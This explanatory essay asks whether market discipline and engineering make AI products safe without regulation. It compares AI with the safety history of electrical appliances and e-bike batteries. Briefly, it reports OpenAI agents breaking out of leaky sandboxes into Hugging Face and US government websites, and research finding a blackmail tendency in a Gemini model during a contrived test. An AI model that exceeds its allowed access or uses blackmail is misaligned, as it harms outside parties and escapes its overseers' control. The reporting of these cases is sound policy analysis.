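# Whether market incentives and internal engineering make AI products safe without external regulation

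## The claim that AI companies will make safe products unprompted

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and can then answer questions, write documents and code, and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. These products can hurt people, for example by giving a patient wrong advice or helping a criminal, and governments are deciding whether to write safety rules for them. Some economists, engineers and investors think governments should hold off. They argue that a company loses money when its product hurts people, and that engineers remove hazards as they find them, as they did with cars, aircraft and electrical appliances (where private testing laboratories also played a part).

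The rules in dispute are external regulation: binding rules on a product that a public authority sets and enforces, usually before harm occurs.

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website to answer questions about medicines. The pharmacy pays a provider, a company that trains a language model and sells access to it. The pharmacy is the deployer, a company that builds a product or service on a provider's model. The user is the customer who asks whether two pills are safe to take together. She did not choose the model, pays nothing for it, and probably does not know which company made it.

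### The argument step by step

The case against regulation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An unsafe product costs its maker money.
2. The maker can find the hazards in its product and fix them.
3. The harm that the product does comes back to the maker.
4. So the maker will choose enough safety without rules.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant tells customers that a dangerous combination of pills is safe. Some of them fall ill, newspapers report it, and the pharmacy switches to a rival provider. A provider that expects this will test its model on drug questions before selling it. Firms make their products safer because buyers leave or pay less when products are dangerous. This pressure is called market discipline, and lawsuits add to it.

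Premise 3 can hold to different degrees, and the degree can determine whether a provider tests its product. Suppose a round of testing costs the provider $1 million and would prevent $3 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. A provider that expects to bear the whole $3 million will pay for the tests. A provider that expects to bear only a fifth of it would spend $1 million to save $600,000, so it will skip them. Premise 1 is still true of the second provider, since its unsafe product does cost it money, but too little to justify the tests. Where the remaining harm falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller, economists call it an externality.

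In a talk, *How to develop AI competitively without falling victim to collective action problems*, the philosopher Amanda Askell listed market incentives, liability law and regulation as the standard reasons for firms to make safe products. She argued that if these are too weak, for instance because buyers know much less about a product than its maker does, competition could push spending on safety below the level that is best for society.

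The claim has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form, which is hard to deny, is that firms have some reason to invest in safety even when no rule requires it. The strong form is that this reason is enough to make AI products safe, so external regulation is unnecessary. A company hiring safety researchers or a customer choosing the more cautious supplier is evidence only for the weak form, but is easily mistaken for evidence of the strong one.

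It also matters who decides what "enough" means in step 4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that nobody elected Altman to make that trade, and cited a poll in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation. A firm could make its products as safe as it considers sensible and still fall well short of what the people exposed to them would choose.

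### What counts as external regulation

People on both sides of this debate often fail to distinguish external regulation from product liability, voluntary standards and certification. The differences matter because many opponents of regulation rely on one of those three to make products safe instead.

Product liability is the legal duty of a maker or seller to pay for harm that a defective product causes. It needs no new statute. *How should AI liability work?* explains that tort law (the law of civil wrongs) applies unless a statute displaces it, and no statute does so for software in general. The essay cites the social media company Snap, which faced liability over a "speed filter" that displayed how fast a user was moving and led to serious car accidents. A regulator could have ordered Snap to remove the filter before anyone crashed, but a court can act only after a victim sues.

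A voluntary standard is a written technical requirement that no law obliges a maker to meet, though insurers, retailers or building codes may demand it. Certification is a statement by an independent tester that a product meets a standard. The pharmacy could refuse to buy from uncertified providers, and if enough deployers did the same, providers would be under real pressure to get certified. A provider could still decline and sell to less careful buyers. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favors a similar approach. He argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems but lack independent standard-setting and auditing, which he prefers to a regulator under White House control. Whether his scheme would amount to external regulation depends on whether a law obliges companies to take part.

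The European Union's AI Act is external regulation in the full sense. Among other things it makes companies report "serious incidents", which it defines as events that lead to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

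A company cannot opt out of the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, which applies whether or not a victim sues. But binding rules can be clumsy. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that lawmakers wrote the definition of "serious incident" for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models.

At a White House lunch, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment dated September 29, 2026. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, the document recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Without an enforcer, the commitment is voluntary, even with the president's signature. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's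 Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes founders and venture capitalists at San Francisco's Tech Week as enthusiastic about the government's hands-off approach.

### Who holds which part

Few prominent people defend all four steps. Most defend one or two of the premises and are vaguer about the conclusion.

Yann LeCun defends premise 2. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, and was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded AMI Labs. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes in full a Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that an AI takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once. He compared this to building a car with no seat belts, no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that nobody would have built the first transatlantic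 jet and filled it with passengers without testing it. Airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering, and he expects the same of AI.

TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's jet comparison, pointing out that thousands of passengers died during that trial and error, which he had not mentioned. Engineers learned partly from the crashes, a method that works when each failure is small enough to survive and clear enough to diagnose. Muehlhauser, a former director of an institute that studies risks from advanced AI, raised a different problem. He wrote that the people LeCun was answering fear a machine that pursues exactly the goal it was given and wrecks things the goal left out, not a malevolent one. Such an omission is much harder to see in advance than a missing brake on an engineer's drawing.

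LeCun applied the same reasoning to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done what they were asked to do, and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed." He called such incidents "totally preventable." He may well be right, and if so the incident supports premise 2. It also counts against step 4, because OpenAI had good commercial reasons to build a secure sandbox and, by LeCun's account, built a bad one. Görgen adds that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that the company did not notice the intrusion when it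 happened, so it could not have fixed the problem then.

LeCun, though, should not be counted as a believer in the strong form of the claim. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place, but left open who should set them, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) in iNews24. *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of another of his talks, reports that he compared AI to airplanes, which he said careful engineering and regulation together had made safe.

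Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and president, defends premise 1. In an interview published by McDowell (2026), she told Stanford business students that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, which are risk-averse. She said they do not want a model that makes things up or produces harmful answers, so it is "really good for business to be safe." A December 2025 Fortune profile, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, likewise credits the company's safety focus with helping it win large corporate customers.

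But Amodei said that safety and revenue were fully aligned only "until pretty recently" and now diverge over time, because models gain abilities faster than the company can work out the risks. Her example was a model that Anthropic held back, because of what it could do in a cyberattack, until the necessary software flaws had been patched. Customers wanted it anyway, and refusing them was uncomfortable. The company's sense of mission delayed the release despite this pressure from buyers. Asked about government, she said that sensible regulation "will need to be part of the story." Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, who has called for binding rules, was blunter. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported, he said that the company is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes that pressure harder to bear, which it would not do if safety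 simply paid for itself.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, comes closer to making the whole argument. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he expects many organizations to supply many competing AIs, with law and competition pushing each of them toward civil and lawful behavior. Organizations test their systems in detail, he writes, because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their systems cause. He states premise 3 explicitly when he writes that if an AI misbehaves, its makers and their customers "mostly pay the price." He concedes that firms sometimes cheat customers in ways the customers can't see, or hurt everyone a little, through pollution for example, but he thinks such cases are rare.

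Hanson also makes a large exception for failures that might hurt outsiders more than the organizations responsible. In those cases, he would extend liability law and perhaps require the organizations to carry enough insurance. An insurance requirement is itself a binding rule that applies before any harm occurs. He therefore roughly accepts the strong form of the claim for harm that stays between maker and customer, and favors liability plus some light regulation for harm that reaches others. He does not try to measure how much of AI's harm reaches others, which is an empirical question.

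The strong form of the claim, without exceptions, comes from commentators such as a contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog on American law. The post grants that AI is not perfectly safe and will disrupt society, but proposes competition under the rule of law as the remedy, rather than "the tyranny of the regulator." Others favor self-regulation for political reasons. CEPA's *A high voltage vision to regulate AI* predicts that industry lobbying and Republican opposition will block strict federal legislation and suggests that a self-regulatory model could pass, while an article in City Journal calls self-regulation the best prospect for sensible measures. These forecasts may be good, but Congress's failure to pass a rule would not be evidence that the rule is unnecessary.

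Most leading developers do not publicly endorse the strong form of the claim. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and describes leading AI companies as increasingly vocal about the need to regulate the most advanced models, though without proposing clear rules. Some competitors have pushed back. These statements do not refute the strong form, because large firms can gain from rules that burden small ones more. Still, anyone who argues that AI companies need no outside rules has to explain why so many of them ask for some.

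Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, rejects the strong form of this claim in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, a Brookings article of September 2026. He and Blair Levin had given the reason in a 2024 Brookings piece, *With AI we need both competition and safety*: without enforceable standards for every firm, some will cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences.

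### Three classes of harm

Hanson's exception for outsiders points to the main reason the strong form of the claim can't be judged true or false as a whole. Premise 3 can be nearly true of one kind of harm and quite false of another, even when the same model causes both.

The argument is strongest when a product harms its buyer or user. Amodei told her Stanford audience that people very often ask Claude medical questions, and that Claude is sometimes wrong. A parent who follows a wrong answer about a sick child suffers the harm directly and can stop using the product, warn others, and sue. Even so, harm to a user may have little effect on the provider. The pharmacy's customer has no contract with the provider, so her injury affects the provider only if the pharmacy hears of it, traces it to the model, and cares enough to switch.

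AI products can harm people who neither bought nor used them, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Such people have no subscription to cancel, and OpenAI's customers had little reason to cancel theirs because their own service worked as before. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called the incident the "responsibility of OpenAI management", according to Forlini. Calling a company responsible does not by itself make the company pay for any of the damage. Victims have to rely on a court or the company's goodwill for compensation.

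Catastrophic harm is harm so large that no company could pay for it, and much of it may be irreversible. One example is a model that helps a group build a biological weapon, which Amodei named among the risks that Anthropic works to prevent. The victims would mostly be strangers, but the size of the harm also affects the company's incentive, because a company cannot lose more than everything it has. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the firm, making it ten times worse adds nothing to the firm's expected loss or to what a purely profit-seeking firm would spend to prevent it. LeCun's route to safety is also less useful here, because a society may not get a second attempt after the first failure.

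## How electrical appliances became safe

Electrical appliances are a good example for opponents of AI regulation. A private laboratory wrote many of the American safety standards for appliances, most makers adopted those standards before any federal rule required it, and far fewer people now die of electric shocks at home. But public authorities also intervened at several points, so the example supports the market argument only to the extent that private firms caused the improvement.

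### Fire insurers and their laboratory

Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, grew out of the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, a showcase for electric light. According to Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, a company history, fires kept breaking out in the exhibition's Palace of Electricity, and the city's fire insurers turned to an electrical inspector named William Henry Merrill for help. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* reports that none of the fires was major, and Merrill came away convinced that electrical goods needed testing. One of UL's successor organizations now also certifies AI products, under UL 3115.

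Fire insurers had a reason to pay for that, because they had to compensate the owner of a burned building whichever company made the faulty socket. The cost of bad wiring therefore fell on firms that could act to reduce it. Two insurers' organizations gave Merrill modest support. He bought $350 of equipment, set up above a fire patrol station, and ran his first test on March 24, 1894, on an asbestos paper whose maker said it would neither absorb water nor burn. The paper did absorb water, but Merrill couldn't make it burn.

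Within five years his laboratory had done 1,000 tests, and in 1898 it published a list of the fittings and devices that had passed. UL's 1901 charter describes contracts with manufacturers "respecting the recommendation thereof to insurance organizations." A manufacturer submitted a product, UL tested it, and insurers learned which products were less likely to start a fire. From 1905 UL also sent inspectors to the factories, since a manufacturer could otherwise submit a good sample and then sell something worse.

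In 1916, manufacturers' testing fees began to cover UL's costs, and the insurers' direct support ended. Depending on these fees gave UL some reason to be lenient with manufacturers, but its record on electric irons suggests that it wasn't. Irons reached the market in 1912 and frequently started fires. Wernick reports that UL listed none until 1926, when a model with automatic temperature control passed. Irons became very popular in the meantime. UL could withhold its label for 14 years, but it couldn't stop sales, and many buyers seem not to have cared about the missing label.

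UL's standards had more force when someone with power over the buyer required them, as insurers sometimes did. In the early 1920s, an aircraft owner needed a UL certificate to get insurance, and UL certified 35 planes before the federal government took over air safety. Electrical codes also gave the standards force. UL's engineers helped write early versions of the National Electrical Code, a set of model wiring rules. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the code, and once a city or state adopts it, inspectors there can reject wiring that violates it.

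Workplace rules also led to product testing. According to a companion entry on Encyclopedia.com, local inspectors and the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration often insist that UL or another laboratory test a product before they allow its use. The entry explains that UL can't approve products itself because only a government body can do that.

Electrical codes that cities enforce and workplace rules that federal agencies enforce are external regulation, even when a private body wrote the technical text. They mostly bind builders and employers, not manufacturers, so a company could lawfully sell an untested hair dryer for use in a home whose wiring had passed every inspection.

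### The hair dryer

A typical hair dryer blows air across a bare wire coil that carries current. If the dryer falls into a full bathtub, current can flow through the water and the person in it. In the early 1980s, about 18 Americans a year died in hair dryer accidents, most of them this way, according to a 1996 account by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that oversees household products.

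The agency recommended improvements to UL's standard, which UL tightened in stages:

- **March 1980:** a picture on the cord, and in the instructions, warning people not to use the dryer in the bathtub.
- **May 1985:** a polarized plug, which fits into the socket only one way round, so that the dryer's switch always cuts the live wire. Makers also had to include a leaflet about protective devices for bathroom outlets.
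- **October 1987:** protection against electrocution if the dryer falls into water while switched off. (A dryer that is off but plugged in still has live current as far as the switch.)
- **January 1991:** the same protection while the dryer is switched on.

In the last two stages, the protection comes from a ground-fault circuit interrupter or a similar device. An ordinary circuit breaker does not protect a bather, because a small fraction of one ampere can stop a heart and the breaker, which is designed to keep wires from overheating, typically trips only above 15 or 20 amperes.

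An interrupter compares two currents instead. In a healthy circuit, all the current that enters the dryer through one wire returns through the other. Suppose a dryer that draws 10 amperes falls into a tub, and 0.02 amperes escape through the bather to the ground. Only 9.98 amperes return, and the interrupter detects the difference and cuts the power in a fraction of a second. *Substantial Product Hazard List* (Falvey, Chao and Pollitzer, 2010), a set of staff papers for the commission, puts the threshold at no more than 0.006 amperes. Some dryers use a variant with an extra wire in the cord, which detects water inside the dryer. Both kinds are built into the bulky plug with "Test" and "Reset" buttons that American hair dryers now have.

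Reported deaths fell at each stage. The figures in CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011), which cover only electrocutions from water, start a little lower than the 18 a year in the earlier account:

| Period | Main protection in UL's standard | Reported deaths | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1986 | Warnings; polarized plug from 1985 | 110 | 15.7 |
| 1987–1990 | Interrupter works when the dryer is off | 39 | 9.75 |
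| 1991–1997 | Interrupter works when it is on or off | 12 | 1.7 |
| 1998–2007 | The same, with most older dryers gone | 3 | 0.3 |

Hair dryer deaths had already fallen considerably when the final stage took effect. They averaged about four a year from 1990 to 1992, with two in 1992. Because a hair dryer lasts four to seven years, deaths kept falling through the 1990s as households threw out their old ones.

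In the same years, campaigns also warned people about water and electricity, and since 1975 the National Electrical Code had called for interrupters in new or renovated bathrooms. To separate the effect of the standard from these other changes, Falvey and colleagues compared hair dryers with consumer products in general. Electrocutions from all consumer products fell by 36% between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, from 340 a year to 216, while reported hair dryer deaths fell by more than 90%. If hair dryer deaths had also fallen by only 36%, about 10 people a year would still have been dying, instead of fewer than two. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the changes to the dryer itself were saving around eight lives a year. The agency's staff had expected the new standard to cut deaths by about half, so it did better than they predicted.

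By CPSC's account, the agency did the early research. Its staff studied how small children behave and estimated that if the interrupter worked only when the dryer was off, about eight children under 10 would still die each year. That estimate led to the 1991 requirement. The staff also showed that an interrupter could be made small enough for a hair dryer. A leading manufacturer, which the agency does not name, then developed the idea into a cheap component. UL required it from a set date, so a company that added the part did not have to worry that UL-listed rivals would save money by leaving it out.

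This is an agency's description of its own success, so it may overstate the agency's role. It omits, for example, that the 1990 edition of the National Electrical Code required the full protection before UL's requirement took effect. Still, the division of labor is believable. The manufacturer was good at making the part cheap, but the record contains no sign that it or any competitor had tried to do so before the agency showed it was possible.

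The federal rule came last, in 2011, when deaths were already rare. It classifies any hair dryer without this protection as a "substantial product hazard." CPSC estimated that more than 95% of the dryers on sale already complied, and the three largest suppliers, with 92% of the market, all sold complying dryers. About 23 million dryers were sold each year, so at most about 1.15 million of them lacked the protection. Nearly the whole industry had therefore adopted a cheap safety feature without a federal rule specifically requiring it.

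That is a success for a voluntary standard, but the agency had been pressing companies that didn't comply for years. Between 1991 and 2010 there were 30 recalls of hair dryers that lacked the protection. In 2002 the agency wrote to manufacturers and importers that its staff considered such dryers defective. Some firms had been selling unprotected models as "professional" equipment, and the agency told them that this label made no difference if consumers could buy the dryers. Officials have also seized unprotected dryers at ports and destroyed them. A company that ignored the voluntary standard was therefore taking a legal risk long before 2011.

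The hair dryer rule is also a selected example. Congress allows the agency to write this kind of rule only where a voluntary standard has already reduced injuries and most products already comply. Anyone who looks through such rules for evidence will therefore find voluntary standards that worked and miss the ones that failed.

### Interrupters in the wall

The same device, when installed in a wall, also protects people from appliances that have no interrupter of their own. ESFI's *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters*, a page by an electrical safety campaign group, lists when the National Electrical Code began to require it in each place: outdoor outlets in 1971, bathrooms in 1975, garages in 1978, kitchens and unfinished basements in 1987, and laundry rooms in 2005. In the 1970s, consumer products electrocuted an average of 491 Americans a year. Between 2011 and 2023 the average was 41, even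 though homes were using about twice as much electricity as in the late 1970s.

CPSC's *Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)* gives figures for part of that time, 270 deaths in 1990 and 180 in 2001, and says that interrupters "contributed significantly" to the fall. ESFI claims a much larger effect, estimating that deaths from consumer products would be 1,118% higher without the requirements. Applied to 41 deaths a year, that comes to about 500, slightly more than in the 1970s, so ESFI is in effect crediting interrupters with the entire decline.

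Interrupters can't account for the whole decline in electrocutions. UL and other bodies tightened standards for many appliances in these decades, and public campaigns told people about the danger. ESFI's totals also point to other causes. Electrocutions that did not involve consumer products fell by two-thirds, from about 610 a year to about 208, and interrupters in kitchens and bathrooms can have had little to do with most of that drop. Deaths from consumer products fell faster, by 92%, so it is reasonable to credit interrupters and safer appliances with a good part of the difference, though how much each contributed is unknown.

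The code also worked slowly, because it applies mainly to new buildings and renovations. Five to eleven years after it began to require interrupters in bathrooms, hair dryers were still killing about 16 people a year, many of them presumably in older homes. The product standard worked better for this hazard. It solved this problem by building the interrupter into the dryer's plug, since people replace a hair dryer far more often than they rewire a bathroom.

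CPSC warned that an interrupter can fail while the outlet goes on supplying power. With the designs of the time, a homeowner would discover the failure only by pressing the test button. A household that never pressed it would not know it had lost its protection, so it would have no reason to complain or to prefer another brand. In 2005 the agency's staff met with manufacturers to encourage them to develop interrupters that test themselves.

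### New York's e-bike batteries

Hair dryer makers adopted UL's standard almost universally, but sellers of electric bicycles in New York did not, at least until the city required them to. New York State legalized e-bikes in 2020, and delivery workers bought large numbers of them. An overcharged or damaged lithium-ion battery can go into "thermal runaway," in which heat from a chemical reaction causes an explosion and then a self-sustaining fire. UL had standards for e-bikes, scooters and their batteries, but no law required sellers to meet them, and many sold cheaper products that didn't. *Battery found at deadly Sunset Park fire days after similar blaze* (Khalifeh, 2026) quotes Mike Fritz, an e-bike consultant, who said the fires came mainly from "low-cost, cheaply, poorly made" battery packs. In 2023 battery fires killed 18 people in the city.

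A buyer can see the price of a battery but not how well it is made. Even a buyer who knows the risk may not take all of it into account, because an apartment fire can also kill the neighbors. The only person to die in one of these fires in 2025 was a 76-year-old woman in a Queens pizzeria. According to UL Standards & Engagement, the organization that now writes UL's standards, a device caught fire just outside the bathroom and trapped her inside.

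Since September 2023, a city law has banned the sale, lease or rental of an e-bike or scooter unless an accredited laboratory has certified its battery and electrical system. A second law, which FDNY's *Local Law 40 of 2023* (2025) describes, raised the penalties in 2024 and gave the fire department power to enforce the ban. Deaths then fell dramatically, and in 2026 they rose again:

| Year | Battery fires | Fires inside buildings | Deaths |
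|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 268 | 178 | 18 |
| 2024 | 277 | 144 | 6 |
| 2025 | 292 | 149 by November | 1 |
| 2026, to November | 423 | 161 | 9, or 15 if a battery caused the Sunset Park fire |

UL Standards & Engagement presents the fall from 18 deaths to one as evidence that its standards work, although it also credits public education and a trade-in program. Certification seems unlikely to be the main cause, because it is supposed to stop batteries from catching fire, and the number of fires rose slightly between 2023 and 2024 while deaths fell by two-thirds.

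Outdoor fires rose from 90 to 133, while fires inside buildings fell from 178 to 144. FDNY (2025) took this as a sign that residents were following its advice to charge and store batteries outside. That year the department spent $1 million on advertising and inspected 585 e-bike shops, a quarter more than the year before. Publicity probably explains much of the shift outdoors. But indoor fires fell by only 19%, so it doesn't explain the whole fall in deaths, some of which was probably luck.

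Certification may still have helped, even if the effect isn't visible in the yearly totals. The law covers sales, so uncertified batteries that people already owned stayed in use, as old hair dryers did. If the number of e-bikes in the city grew, a steady number of fires would mean that the average e-bike had become less dangerous. The effect of certification is also hard to separate from that of the inspections, which were partly meant to catch shops selling uncertified batteries.

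The 2026 figures are worse on every count. In *FDNY grapples with lithium-ion danger, EMS shortages and a building collapse* (Hanssen, Webb and Shwe, 2026), First Deputy Commissioner Daniel Flynn reported 423 fires so far in 2026, against 256 by the same point in 2025. But 155 of the 167 extra fires happened outdoors. Flynn attributed the rise partly to better reporting and partly to people throwing batteries in the trash. In *'Everyone Should Be Furious'*, Lebowitz (2026) found 87 fires in garbage trucks by mid-October and quoted specialists who think that many batteries are reaching the end of their lives at once. If they are right, some of the fires still come from batteries that people bought years ago, perhaps before the law.

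The deaths are harder to interpret, because a single fire can change the year's total substantially. The first fatal battery fire of 2026 was on June 26, according to FDNY (2026). By mid-October there had been five deaths, and a fire in a Bronx apartment building later that month brought the total to nine. On November 5 a house fire in Sunset Park, Brooklyn, killed six people. Firefighters found a lithium-ion battery there, but in mid-November officials were still investigating whether charred bikes at the site had started the fire, according to WNYC's *As battery fires rise*. If they did, the year's total would be 15, not far below 2023. Because the totals vary this much, the single death in 2025 was not good evidence that the problem had gone away.

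Uncertified batteries are also still on sale. FireRescue1's *NYC e-bike shop sweep finds 136 violations amid deadly battery fires* (2026) reports that New York City inspectors visited more than 200 shops in August and September 2026 and recorded 136 violations, including uncertified batteries and illegally fast bikes. The city can fine shops, but it has no control over what enters the country. In October, three New York members of Congress urged the CPSC to finish a proposed national rule on e-bike batteries, according to *New York lawmakers press federal agency on e-bike battery safety rule* (2026). The city's 2025 trade-in program has ended, according to The Riverdale Press' *Sanchez and city council hold hearing on lithium ion-battery safety* (2026).

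New York's law has not solved the problem, so the city's experience is not yet proof that mandatory certification works. It is also poor evidence that products become safe without regulation. The certification requirement, inspections, advertising and trade-in program may each have saved lives, and all were government measures. Before 2023, when UL's standards were voluntary, many buyers and sellers disregarded them.

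### How far the history supports the market argument

The appliance record is good evidence for premise 2, that makers can find and fix hazards. Once someone showed that a small interrupter was feasible, a manufacturer made it cheap and the industry put it in nearly every hair dryer. The record also shows that private bodies can write demanding technical rules. When the CPSC finally wrote its own rule for hair dryers, it cited sections of UL's standards instead of drafting new ones.

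Television sets support the market argument better than the hair dryer does. In the early 1950s their glass picture tubes sometimes imploded. Wernick writes that UL worked with manufacturers on shields and laminated glass to keep the tubes from shattering, and gave its mark only to sets that had passed more than 45 tests. This was about two decades before Congress created the CPSC. There may be many more such successes, which are easy to overlook because no agency counted the injuries or published a report afterwards.

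The evidence for step 4, that makers will choose enough safety without rules, is much weaker. Electric irons sold well for 14 years without a UL listing, and uncertified batteries sold well in New York. Hair dryers did become safe, but a federal agency, the CPSC, helped by doing research, proposing requirements and backing recalls. We can't test whether UL and the manufacturers would have made them safe without the CPSC. They might have done so later, but at 16 deaths a year the delay would have mattered.

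The contrast between dryers and batteries is probably due partly to the structure of the two industries. Three companies had almost the whole hair dryer market, and each had a brand to protect and a lot to lose from a recall. E-bike batteries come from many sources, often without a name that buyers would recognize, which makes it easier for their makers to ignore a voluntary standard.

When a hair dryer kills someone, the victim is usually the person using it. An e-bike battery can kill a family down the hall, and the voluntary standard in New York failed on this kind of product, which endangers people other than its user. The history of electrical appliances includes no catastrophic harm. Because hair dryers killed people one at a time, the CPSC and UL had more than a decade to get from a warning label to full protection.

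## Safety engineering in appliances and in language models compared

Premise 2 of the market argument is that a maker can find and fix the hazards in its product. This was true for the hair dryer. Whether it is true for AI depends on how well the appliance engineer's method works on a language model.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, describes that method for writers of product standards. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society." A product that is safe by this definition can still occasionally hurt someone. A companion document, IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for low voltage equipment*, adds advice for electrical goods.

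### The engineer's steps and their nearest equivalents

An engineer designing an electric kettle first works out who will use it, including children, and what they will do with it, including predictable misuse such as washing it in the sink. Then she lists the hazards and addresses them in the order of priority set by ISO/IEC. Safe design comes first, because it is likely to keep working. Guards come second, because even good ones fail or people get around them. Warnings come last, because users may ignore them. She then tests whether the measures work.

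| Step | Electric kettle | Nearest step for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| List the hazards | Shock, scalding, fire | Wrong advice, help with crimes, dangerous actions by agents |
| Remove them by design | Plastic body, short cord | Data selection, safety training |
| Add guards | Fuse, earth wire, cut-out for an empty kettle | Filters on requests and answers |
| Warn about the rest | "Do not put in water" | A notice that answers may be wrong |
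| Test | Laboratory tests against a written standard | Fixed sets of test questions, red teaming |
| Follow the product in use | Injury reports, recalls | Staged release, monitoring, withdrawal |

Data selection means choosing the text that a model learns from. A provider can leave out instructions for making weapons, or remove examples of bad behavior before fine-tuning, the later rounds of training that shape how a model responds. This is less dependable than leaving a dangerous part out of a kettle. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, such as confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. They traced both traits largely to the teacher, another model that had written the example answers for fine-tuning. With some small sets of prompts, getting the answers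 from a different teacher removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda don't know exactly which examples, or which features of them, pass the behavior on.

Safety training changes the model itself. Trainers show it examples of good answers, or reward the better answers it gives to many prompts, which makes similar answers more likely. This changes what the model tends to do but may leave the dangerous ability in place, and someone could bring it back out. A kettle's plastic body has no such underlying ability to conduct electricity.

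Filters are guards in the engineering sense. An input filter, often a smaller model, checks each request and blocks dangerous ones, and an output filter does the same with answers. Filters block the hazard but don't remove it. ISO/IEC does not allow warnings to replace safe design or guards. A small-print warning that the assistant can make mistakes does little for the pharmacy's customer, who can't tell which answers are wrong.

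AI companies test their models in several ways. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors deliberately look for bad behavior. Companies also use red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behavior, often for pay. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a bounty program that rewards anyone who finds a serious way past the company's safeguards. Anthropic then set out to build an automated system that could match the program's hundreds of participants combined. In October 2026, it said it had met that goal, after comparing the system with bounties on its biological weapons filters.

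Language models have an advantage over kettles after release because the provider usually runs the model on its own servers. The provider can start with a few customers, watch what happens, and replace a faulty version for everyone at once. Unprotected hair dryers, by contrast, stayed in American bathrooms for years after the standard changed. Providers lose this advantage with open-weight models, because anyone can download the files and keep them.

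Every step in appliance safety engineering has some equivalent for language models. How much protection these equivalents give depends on whether anyone can specify correct behavior, tests cover real use, safeguards fail independently, and someone is trying to break the product.

### Specifying correct behavior

A standard can require a kettle to switch off within a set time after boiling, and a laboratory can check this with a stopwatch. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist at an engineering firm, writes in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that engineers go much further when a device must work the first time. His colleagues at the firm built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and an instrument that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device should do and in what conditions, and they could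 predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They compared those predictions with masses of test measurements, because a mismatch could reveal a problem that nobody had thought of, even in a device that passed.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI urged researchers to write specifications with hundreds of pages of specific behaviors and error tolerances. In reply, Byrnes argues that nobody can write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself. The value of such a system would come from doing things that its makers had not imagined.

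For current models, providers have partly done what Achiam asked. A reader who broadly agreed with Byrnes pointed out that much of the safety work on products like ChatGPT consists of writing a giant specification, which covers what the model should do when someone asks for medical advice or a bioweapon. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before giving them ordinary safety training. Models given identical safety training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents described. Written specifications are therefore useful, but a set of good examples does not determine what a model will learn from them.

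A constitution is still much looser than a safety standard for kettles. "Give careful medical advice" sets no limit that a tester can measure, and doctors disagree about what it requires. Caution can also create hazards. ISO/IEC tells standards writers to check that the remedy for one risk does not create another, and an assistant that refuses every question about medicines cannot warn a customer who is about to take the wrong pills.

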